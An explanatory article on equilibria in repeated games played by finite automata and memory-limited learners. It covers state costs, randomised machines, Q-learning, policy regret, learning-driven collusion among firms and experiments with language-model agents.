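To find out which outcomes are possible, Rubinstein proves two results about the cycle that play eventually enters. The first is that no machine uses the same state twice within a cycle. Suppose Ann's machine is in the same state in rounds 3 and 7 of a ten-round cycle, and that no state of either machine recurs in fewer than four rounds. Bob could repeat his moves from rounds 3 to 6 forever, because they return Ann's machine to the same state. If those four rounds gave him more than his overall average, he would gain by repeating them, and if they gave him less, he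 would gain by skipping them. So they must give him exactly his average. But then he can get the same payoff from the four-round loop with four states, whereas his current machine must have at least five.

The second result is that the players always change their actions at the same time. Suppose that both cooperate in the first round of a three-round cycle, only Ann defects in the second, and only Bob defects in the third. Each averages 4/3, which the folk theorem allows. Bob uses one state for each round, although he cooperates in both of the first two. He could instead stay in a single cooperating state until he sees Ann defect, and then defect in the next round. Play would be the same, but he would need two states instead of three, so this cycle is not an equilibrium.

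Since each player has only two actions, either the players' moves match in every round of the cycle, or exactly one player cooperates in each round.

If both players make the same move as each other in every round, the cycle cannot include any cooperation. A player who defects in a round of mutual cooperation gains 1. Every state of the opponent's machine belongs to the cycle, so a defection can only move the machine to another point in the cycle, and the defector skips the rounds in between. This deters the defection only if the skipped rounds are better than average. They must therefore include some mutual cooperation, and the stretch up to and including the last such round is also better than average. Defecting in that round must in turn make the player skip a better-than-average stretch, and so on. Because the cycle is finite, this chain of stretches eventually returns to a round it has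 already visited, having covered a whole number of cycles. The average over whole cycles equals the overall average, so the stretches cannot all be above it.

### Taking turns

The remaining possibilities are constant defection and taking turns exploiting each other. The simplest machine for taking turns starts Ann in the Take state and Bob in the Give state.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
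|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Defect | Give | Take |
| Give | Cooperate | Take | Take |

Each player's payoff alternates between 3 and −1, for an average of 1. If Bob defects when it is his turn to give, Ann's machine stays in Take and keeps defecting until he cooperates. The punishment needs no extra states because Take is also part of normal play. Neither player can do as well with one state, since always defecting averages 0 and always cooperating averages 0.5. No larger machine averages more than 1. These comparisons are the same in every round, so the equilibrium is semi-perfect.

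The turns can also be unequal. If Ann exploits Bob in two rounds out of three, she averages 5/3, he averages 1/3, and each needs three states. In general, if Ann exploits Bob in a share a of the rounds and he exploits her in the rest, she averages 4a − 1 and he averages 3 − 4a. Both averages must be above 0, so a must be between 1/4 and 3/4. It must also be a rational number, because the cycle has a finite number of rounds. The two averages always add to 2, half the total from mutual cooperation. The only other semi-perfect equilibrium payoff is 0 each, from constant defection.

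### Ordinary equilibria between machines

In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) require only that the machines be optimal at the start of the game. This brings back equilibria in which the players demonstrate that they can punish each other before they cooperate. Their structural results hold for many ways of trading off payoffs against the number of states, not only for lexicographic preferences.

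In equilibrium, the two machines have the same number of states. A best response never needs more states than the opponent's machine has, so a player with the larger machine could use fewer states without lowering its payoff. For the same reason, neither player can raise its payoff by using a larger machine, so each equilibrium is still an equilibrium when states are free.

The states of the two machines also match one to one. Both machines go through all their states before any state recurs, then repeat a common cycle, so each state of Ann's machine always coincides with the same state of Bob's. Their actions match in the same way, so if one player's move is the same in two rounds, the other's is too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two players' moves therefore either match in every round or differ in every round, including during the opening.

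The table compares some average payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Rubinstein's argument against cycles that include mutual cooperation works the same way in that game.

| Ann's and Bob's averages | How they get them | States are free | States have a tiny cost | Machines must also stay optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both always defect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | Both cooperate in half the rounds and defect in the rest | Yes | Yes | No |
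| 3 and 3 | Both cooperate after an opening | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | They take equal turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.5 and 1.5 | Ann exploits Bob in seven rounds out of ten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.5 and 2.25 | Ann exploits Bob in one round out of four, and both cooperate in the rest | Yes | No | No |

When memory states cost nothing, the equilibrium payoffs fill a region. With a tiny cost per state, only two lines of that region remain. On one line, both players get the same average payoff, between 1 and 3. On the other, their average payoffs add up to 5 and each player gets more than 1.

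Rubinstein and Abreu call this change a "striking discontinuity", because reducing the cost further does not bring back the other payoffs. When states have no cost, a player is indifferent between keeping an unused threat and dropping it, so any cost makes dropping it better.

This can happen even when costs are not infinitesimal. Suppose each state lowers a player's payoff by c. In the donation game, each player then earns 2 − 2c with the Showoff machine, while a player who always defects against it earns 1.5 − c. The pair remains an equilibrium as long as c is at most 1/2.

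### Counting states without charging for them

Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, study discounted games and measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that describes it, without penalizing players for using more states. By this measure, grim trigger has a complexity of two even if nobody ever defects.

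Because the second state does not lower the players' payoffs, they have no reason to drop it. Kalai and Stanford prove that strategies of finite complexity can approximate every subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. Equilibria therefore disappear because each state lowers a player's payoff, not because players are restricted to finite machines.

They also find that in such equilibria, except in special cases, a player's complexity is at most the product of the opponents' complexities. For example, a player who faces machines with two and three states needs at most six. Those machines can be in at most six combinations of states, and if each combination has a single best move, nothing else about the past affects what the player does. With two players, each one's complexity is at most the other's, so the two are equal. Rubinstein and Abreu reach the same conclusion, but they assume that players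 try to save states, which is not assumed here.

### Randomising over machines

In Rubinstein and Abreu's model, each player chooses a single machine, and the number of states matters only when payoffs are equal. A player would therefore add a million states for a tiny gain in payoff. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, change both assumptions. Their players may draw a machine at random before play, and each player's utility is the long-run average payoff minus a cost c for each state in the machine. Hernández and Solan then let c shrink to zero and require the total cost of each machine to shrink to zero too.

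With these changes, the folk theorem holds again for two-player games. Every possible pair of payoffs that gives both players more than their minimum is an equilibrium payoff, provided these pairs fill a region rather than a line. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to without randomising.

Randomising can help even when players have lexicographic preferences, because a player wants to keep a state that play might reach. Hernández and Solan give an example in which each player chooses A, B or D. If either chooses D, both get 0. If both choose A or both choose B, each gets 1. If one chooses A and the other B, Ann gets 3 and Bob 2. Each player tosses a coin before play. Both choose D for a long opening, and then each picks A or B according to the coin. For a fixed number of rounds after that, each repeats the other's pick. A final D marks the end of this stretch,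 which they then repeat.

The coin tosses determine whether the players get 1 each or 3 and 2 in these rounds, so their expected averages are close to 2 and 1.5. No pair of definite machines can give these payoffs in equilibrium. Ann's machine needs one set of states if Bob picks A and another if he picks B. She uses only one set in any game, but she cannot drop the other because she doesn't know in advance which she will need.

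### Hiding the states that do two jobs

The proof of the folk theorem also uses randomisation in another way. Hernández and Solan explain it with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are standard. They show how Ann can average 7/6 and Bob 19/6, which is impossible if each chooses a machine without randomising. Play has three phases, whose lengths depend on a large number k.

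| Phase | What the players do | Length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Both defect | k³ |
| Babbling | Blocks of mutual cooperation alternate with blocks of mutual defection | 2k² + k + 1 |
| Regular | Both defect once, both cooperate twice, then only Bob defects three times | 6, repeated for ever |

The punishment states are used because the game starts with them, as with the Showoff machine. If a machine detects that the other player has departed from the plan, it returns to its first state and restarts the long punishment.

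In the regular phase, the players do not change their moves at the same time. If each had separate states for this phase, a player could drop some of them by using the other's moves as a cue. Instead, the players reuse states from the babbling phase. Ann's machine needs no extra states for the regular phase, and Bob's needs only three. Neither player can use a smaller machine, because it would not get through the opening.

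But reusing states creates a weakness. Bob's machine uses three of its defecting states in both phases, so in those states it has to accept defection from Ann during the babbling phase and cooperation during the regular phase. If Ann knew which states these were, she could defect at the first of them in the regular phase. Bob's machine would then continue as if it were still in the babbling phase, in which Ann averages about 2 instead of 7/6.

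Each player picks one of k/4 machines at random. The machines reuse different states, so the other player does not know which states are reused. If Ann guesses wrongly, her moves soon stop matching the moves that Bob's machine requires, and it starts a punishment of k³ rounds.

Ann could try one guess after another, but she would need about k³ states to count through each punishment and keep track of the guesses she has tried. Hernández and Solan show that a machine able to exploit L of Bob's possible machines needs at least L × k³ states and gains at most 12L/k in average payoff. Each state therefore adds at most 12/k⁴ on average, and a somewhat higher cost per state makes the search unprofitable. The cost must also be low enough that the players don't prefer to abandon the plan and use very small machines. With k = 1,000, a cost of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per state satisfies both conditions. Each machine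 then has about a billion states and costs its player about 0.03 in total.

If states were free, or mattered only as a tie-breaker, Ann could use a machine large enough to find the reused states, and this equilibrium would fail. Hernández and Solan do not know which payoffs are possible when players may randomise but have lexicographic preferences. Their theorem also covers only two players. With more players, punishing one may require different moves from punishing another, and it is unclear how a machine could pass through the states for every punishment during normal play.

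### What the number of states leaves out

A cost per state can therefore leave only two lines of payoffs or allow all the payoffs in the folk theorem, depending on whether players may randomise. In Hernández and Solan's model, a player bears a cost for each state of the machine it draws, but randomising over more machines adds no cost. This is reasonable if the mixture describes a population in which each person uses one machine, but less so if a single player has to design hundreds of machines with a billion states each. Hernández and Solan describe their machines as "outrageously large".

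Rubinstein calls his own measure "fairly naive" and suggests that the transitions between states might matter too. In 1990, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram studied players who care first about payoffs, then about having few states and finally about having few transitions. In the turn-taking equilibrium, Ann's machine has two transitions from Take, one for when Bob cooperates and one for when he defects. Since Bob always cooperates at that point, Ann can save a transition by moving to Give regardless of what he does. Bob can then always defect and average 1.5 instead of 1. Banks and Sundaram proved that the only equilibria left are sequences of stage-game equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

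The matching of actions also depends on how one describes the stage game. Suppose each player in the standard prisoner's dilemma can cooperate in two ways, say by signing in blue or black ink, with no effect on payoffs. In the cycle that gives Ann 3.5 and Bob 2.25, Bob can then sign in black when Ann defects and in blue otherwise, so that both players change their actions at the same time. The cost of states had ruled out these average payoffs, but with two inks they become equilibrium payoffs even without randomisation, by Rubinstein and Abreu's theorem as Hernández and Solan state it.

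The equilibria also depend on whether players save anything by using a smaller machine. Hernández and Solan suggest a variant for organisations that cannot shrink, in which adding states has a cost but dropping existing ones saves nothing. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium again when payoffs are long-run averages, because a larger machine cannot earn more against it and a player gains nothing by dropping the punishing state.

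## Whether learning agents with short memory reach these equilibria

The results so far describe which replies are optimal and which combinations of strategies are stable, but not how players find them. A learning agent has to work out a good strategy from the moves and payoffs it observes, so it may settle on a poor equilibrium or never settle.

### Learning against a fixed opponent

Q-learning is a common way for an agent to estimate by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation. For an agent that remembers K rounds of a repeated game, the situation is the window h. After taking action a, receiving payoff r and reaching window h′, the agent revises its estimate to

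new Q(h, a) = (1 − α) Q(h, a) + α [(1 − δ) r + δ max Q(h′, b)], with the maximum over all actions b.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of new experience. The bracketed expression is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed round in place of the expectation. If the opponent plays a fixed K-memory strategy, the agent faces an MDP, and its estimates approach the true values provided it keeps trying every action in every window and lowers α at a suitable rate.

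Zhu and Lin ran experiments on their theorems in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated traveler's dilemma and Pursuit, in which agents chase targets. The official code, Fernadoo's *Const-Mem*, computes exact best responses in the prisoner's dilemma, including those to strategies from a public library. The experiments in the other two games use learning.

In the usual traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. The example command in the code trains a learner that remembers one round against an opponent that remembers two, for a million matches of at most 20 rounds each.

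The best-response theorem doesn't cover matches with a last round, though counting the rounds can add very little to a learner's payoff. Suppose the opponent opens with 100 and then repeats the learner's last claim. Always claiming 100 earns 2,000 over 20 rounds. A learner who could count the rounds would switch to 99 in the last one and earn 2,001.

A learner can lose more when its memory is one round too short. For example, one opponent in the standard prisoner's dilemma looks at the learner's last two moves. It defects after two defections, cooperates half the time after a defection followed by a cooperation, and otherwise always cooperates. The best response is to cooperate twice, defect once, and repeat.

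| Learner's memory | Strategy | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate with probability 0.88 | 3.03 |
| One round, without randomising | Always cooperate | 3.00 |
| One round, with randomising | Defect after being exploited and a third of the time after mutual cooperation; otherwise cooperate | 3.10 |
| Two rounds | Cooperate twice, then defect | 3.17 |

With one round of memory, the learner can't tell the first cooperation in the cycle from the second. None of the pure one-memory strategies averages more than 3. A Q-learner that stops exploring always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it ends with a pure strategy and does slightly worse here than a memoryless agent that randomises. Its estimates are also no longer guaranteed to converge, because the same remembered round can now occur in different situations, and how often each occurs depends on the learner's own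 behaviour.

In Pursuit, the code covers one agent learning to respond to seven others with fixed strategies, and four agents learning to respond to four others with fixed strategies. The agents use a neural network instead of a table of estimates. In the example commands, the fixed agents base their moves on their last eight observations, while the learners use only their last four and train for 10 million iterations. The theorem would require the learners to use eight, and even those would match its window only if they revealed the full state of the game and everyone's moves.

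### When both players learn

If the opponent is also learning, its strategy changes while the learner is still estimating how to answer it. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* keeps the problem manageable by having the players learn in turn, with one holding its strategy fixed until the other has found the optimal reply. Another approach is for both players to collect a large batch of experience before each update. Meylahn and Janssen (2022) show in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One* that such learning can follow the path in which each player repeatedly switches to its best pure response to the other's current strategy.

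They use computer algebra to find every pair of one-memory strategies at which this process can stop in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt (a coordination game) and hawk-dove (another name for Chicken). Only one pair is possible in all three games, and in it both players use win-stay, lose-shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, two players who use it both defect once and then return to cooperation.

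Whether win-stay, lose-shift is stable depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, a player who defects gets 3 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, instead of 2 and 2. With discount factor δ, the strategy is therefore an equilibrium if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 5 + δ over those two rounds and cooperating yields 3 + 3δ, so defecting is better for every δ below 1.

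A stable equilibrium can still be hard to reach. Ignoring the opening move, the donation game has 16 pure one-memory strategies. Consider a process that starts from one of them at δ = 0.9 and repeatedly replaces the current strategy with the best reply to it, where the reply must be optimal after every history, as Q-learning requires. The process ends at constant defection from 13 of the 16 starting points and at win-stay, lose-shift from two. If it starts at grim trigger, it stays there.

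Tit-for-tat is among the 13. The best reply to it is to cooperate after every history, and the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect every time. Two players who start with tit-for-tat can cooperate in equilibrium, but learning removes the punishments that made cooperation worthwhile.

Players who update simultaneously may never settle. Suppose Ann always defects and Bob uses win-stay, lose-shift. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so at the next update each player switches to the other's strategy, and they keep swapping forever. Of the 256 possible starting pairs, 174 settle and 82 end in swapping of this kind. Only five settle on win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger. These counts treat all starting strategies alike and assume exact best responses, so they aren't estimates of how often actual Q-learners cooperate.

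A longer memory adds stable outcomes. For players with two rounds of memory, *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium* gives a condition that every symmetric pure equilibrium of the learning process must meet, and three examples of such equilibria. By the best-response theorem, these equilibria persist if both players learn with any longer memory.

A high rate of cooperation does not prove that learners have reached an equilibrium. Two agents who cooperate no matter what the other does are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with human players in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, examining both how often they cooperate and which strategies they use to cooperate and to punish deviations.

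A difference in memory sometimes helps learning converge. In matching pennies, let the hider show heads with probability x and the guesser guess heads with probability y. The hider's average payoff is −(2x − 1)(2y − 1). If both players keep adjusting their probabilities to raise their own payoffs, they circle the equilibrium, in which both play like fair coins, without reaching it. If the guesser instead remembers one round and copies the hider's last move, the hider's average payoff becomes −(2x − 1)². This is highest at x = 1/2, so the same kind of adjustment leads the hider directly to a fair coin.

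### Why ordinary regret misleads

Researchers often judge a learning method by its regret. Ordinary regret is the extra payoff the learner would have earned by always playing the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. This measure is sensible if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, but it ignores that an opponent with memory would have responded differently.

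Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what another strategy would have earned, including the effect of the opponent's reactions to that strategy. The table shows both measures for a learner playing the standard prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. The values are long-run averages per round, and the alternative strategies are always cooperating and always defecting.

| Learner's strategy | Average payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
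|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary regret is highest for the best strategy in the table and lowest for the worst. Against any opponent, defecting instead of cooperating gains 2 or 1 in the current round, so each cooperation adds that much to ordinary regret. A learner can therefore bring its ordinary regret per round down to zero only by cooperating in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Against tit-for-tat, its average payoff then falls to 1.

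To reduce policy regret, a learner has to try each action long enough to see how the opponent reacts. This is possible if the opponent responds only to the learner's last m moves. Suppose the learner divides T rounds into blocks of B rounds and repeats one action throughout each block. After at most m rounds of a block, the opponent's response depends only on the action being tested.

Good methods for ordinary problems have regret that grows like √n over n choices. Here there are T/B choices, each affecting B rounds, so this part of the loss grows like B√(T/B), or √(TB). The first m rounds of each block add a loss of order mT/B. The two losses are about equal when B is m^(2/3) T^(1/3), and the total then grows like m^(1/3) T^(2/3). The loss per round shrinks like (m/T)^(1/3), so multiplying the opponent's memory by eight roughly doubles it.

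Without a limit on the opponent's memory, this method can fail. Grim trigger defects forever after one defection, so a learner who tries defecting for one block can't return to mutual cooperation. Comparing only constant actions may also set too low a standard. Against the opponent to whom the best response was two cooperations and a defection, constant cooperation has no policy regret by this measure, but it earns 0.17 less per round than the best response. To compete with every pure two-memory strategy, the learner would need to compare about two million alternatives instead of two.

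### How learning can choose among equilibria

When a game has many equilibria, low regret against one opponent does not determine where several learners end up. Wang and Wu prove in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) that a particular learning rule favours equilibria in which the worst-off player does well.

Play is divided into long epochs, during which nobody changes strategy. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and uses a smooth best response to it, choosing action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/σ), where Q(a) is the action's expected value and σ is a small positive number. Better actions are much more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen.

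At the end of an epoch, each player may test whether its observations fit its belief. If they don't, the player draws a new belief at random. If they do, the player usually keeps the belief, but still draws a new one with probability

ξ^f(V).

Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted payoff the player expects under its belief, and f is an increasing function with positive values. A higher expected payoff therefore makes a player less likely to explore. The epochs have to be long enough to make errors in the tests even rarer than exploration.

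As ξ shrinks to zero, the players spend almost every epoch in an approximate Nash equilibrium that maximizes the lowest f(V) among them. If everyone has the same f, these equilibria are the best ones for the worst-off player. The table shows why for the standard prisoner's dilemma, with ξ = 0.01 and f equal to the average payoff per round.

| Ann's and Bob's averages | Chance that the worse-off player explores after passing a test |
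|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3.5 and 2.25 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 in a million |

In the unequal arrangement, Ann has a strong incentive to stay, but Bob's exploration soon disrupts it. Mutual cooperation lasts longest because neither player gets less than 3.

A player who explores more readily can shift the outcome in its own favour, so designers of learning agents could have a reason to make them explore more readily. Suppose Ann's f is half her average payoff and Bob's is his whole average. If the players are patient and remember enough to sustain any division, the rule selects averages of 3.75 for Ann and 1.875 for Bob, where the two values of f are equal.

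### What a longer recall changes

Wang and Wu apply this result to repeated games in which players base their moves on a window of the last L public signals. As in the proof that K-memory equilibria exist, they treat the window as the state of a finite stochastic game, so strategies with recall L become stationary. At the start of the game, the window contains blanks for rounds that have not yet happened. Windows with blanks occur only then, so players need to restart the game many times within an epoch to gather enough data about them.

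Increasing recall from L to L + 1 never lowers the minimum value that learning selects. Every player can ignore the oldest signal, so all the equilibria with the shorter window remain available, and the learning rule moves play towards any better equilibrium that the extra memory allows.

The minimum payoff may not rise. In a standard prisoner's dilemma with patient players and accurate signals, players who remember only one round can already both average close to 3, and no outcome gives both of them more. The result also concerns only the worst-off player, so another player's payoff may fall.

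Longer recall also makes the search much harder. Players find new beliefs by drawing them at random, and each belief must give the opponent's probability of cooperating in every window. With probabilities in steps of one tenth, there are 11⁵, or about 160,000, possible beliefs for a one-round window that shows both moves, and 11²¹, or about 7 × 10²¹, for a two-round window. The theorem needs even finer steps. It describes how players behave most of the time in the very long run, which may be far longer than any actual market lasts.

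### When learning firms collude

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If each produced 3, both would earn 18, the highest profit they can share equally. Wang and Wu measure collusion with an index that, for equal firms, is

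(average profit per round − one-round equilibrium profit) / (highest shared profit − one-round equilibrium profit).

The index is 0 at a profit of 16, 1/2 at 17 and 1 at 18. When firms differ, Wang and Wu calculate it from the lowest profit.

One round of recall is enough for full collusion in this example if each firm sees the other's exact output. Each firm produces 3 at the start and after any round in which both produced 3, and otherwise produces 4. If firms can produce only whole units, a cheating firm earns at most 20 once and 16 in each later round. Colluding is at least as good when 18 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 16δ, which requires δ to be at least 1/2.

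Wang and Wu let the firms observe outputs with some noise. Under the simple rule above, a single misreading could end collusion for good, so their theorem requires enough patience, long enough recall, accurate enough monitoring and suitable settings for the learning rule. Then every outcome that survives as exploration vanishes gives each firm more than the lowest profit in the one-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, the index can get arbitrarily close to 1. No firm has to aim for a high joint profit. Collusion emerges because a firm that earns little is more likely to explore, so competitive outcomes don't last as long.

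Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but their conclusion applies only to firms that use this learning rule. Each firm knows its own profit function, holds its strategy fixed for long periods and tests explicit beliefs about its rivals, none of which a Q-learner does. The best-reply process for the donation game ended in constant defection from most starting points, even though cooperative equilibria existed, so the learning rule can matter as much as the length of memory.

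### Language models that reason about their opponents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents built on large language models with no special training for repeated games. Other researchers had found that such models often fail to play equilibrium strategies and that small changes in wording can alter their behaviour. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, play still approaches a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

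Each agent starts with several hypotheses about its opponents' strategies and updates the probability of each as it observes play. It then draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. This method is called posterior sampling, and it differs from choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the right hypothesis still acts on a wrong one a tenth of the time. Such mistakes become rarer as evidence accumulates.

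The proof requires the agents' initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they don't rule out in advance what actually happens. It also requires a stage game in which at least one player has a single action that, when the others reply optimally, gives that player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them. The standard prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since a player who defects gets 1 when the other replies optimally, and 1 is also the lowest payoff the other can force. Matching pennies doesn't, because any single action gives −1 when the other replies optimally, while a player who randomizes can't be forced below an average of 0.

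The agents need to predict play correctly only along the path it actually takes. They may stay wrong about what an opponent would have done after moves that nobody made. The theorem also does not identify which equilibrium they approach.

Sampling can even destroy cooperation. Suppose an agent faces grim trigger and believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the opponent always cooperates. While both cooperate, the agent learns nothing, since the two hypotheses predict the same moves. If it redraws its hypothesis every round, it defects the first time it draws the unconditional cooperator, and the chance that this happens within 500 rounds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. It then learns the truth, and both players defect forever, which is also an equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, an agent that maximised its expected payoff would defect only if it believed the chance of an unconditional cooperator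 was above 44 per cent.

Kang allows the agents' strategies to have bounded memory, but the agents may still need a long record to work out which strategy they face, as with the biased coins. A model whose prompt contains only the last few rounds can't always form the same beliefs as one whose prompt contains the whole match.

Kang also analyses agents that only predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply for the current round. These agents approach an equilibrium of the stage game, but they can't support cooperation that depends on future rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the best reply for the current round whatever the agent predicts.

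To test this, Kang ran copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, against each other in five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a game about marketing promotions. One version of the agent used the model's ordinary reasoning, another predicted only the next move, and a third sampled a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and compared plans for the rest of the game. In line with the theory, predicting one move ahead was often enough to reach an equilibrium of the stage game, but only agents that planned further ahead could reliably sustain equilibria that depended on later rounds. Kang also extended the theory to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations, and the simulations supported the same distinction.

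### When a longer history reduces cooperation

OpenTrain, a website that summarises AI research, describes experiments in which seven language models played four games over 500 rounds. Showing the models a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, which the researchers call the "memory curse".

This could happen because a longer window is more likely to contain an accidental defection. If such defections occur in 1 per cent of rounds, a window of two rounds contains none 98 per cent of the time, but a window of 80 rounds contains none only 45 per cent of the time. An agent that defects whenever it can see a past defection will therefore punish far more often with the longer window. Its punishments then enter the other player's record and may provoke further defections.

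This does not contradict the theorems, because a rational player can always ignore the older rounds. A language model may treat everything in its prompt as relevant, so that a longer history changes its strategy even when the old strategy was better. In ten of the 28 combinations, a longer history did not reduce cooperation.
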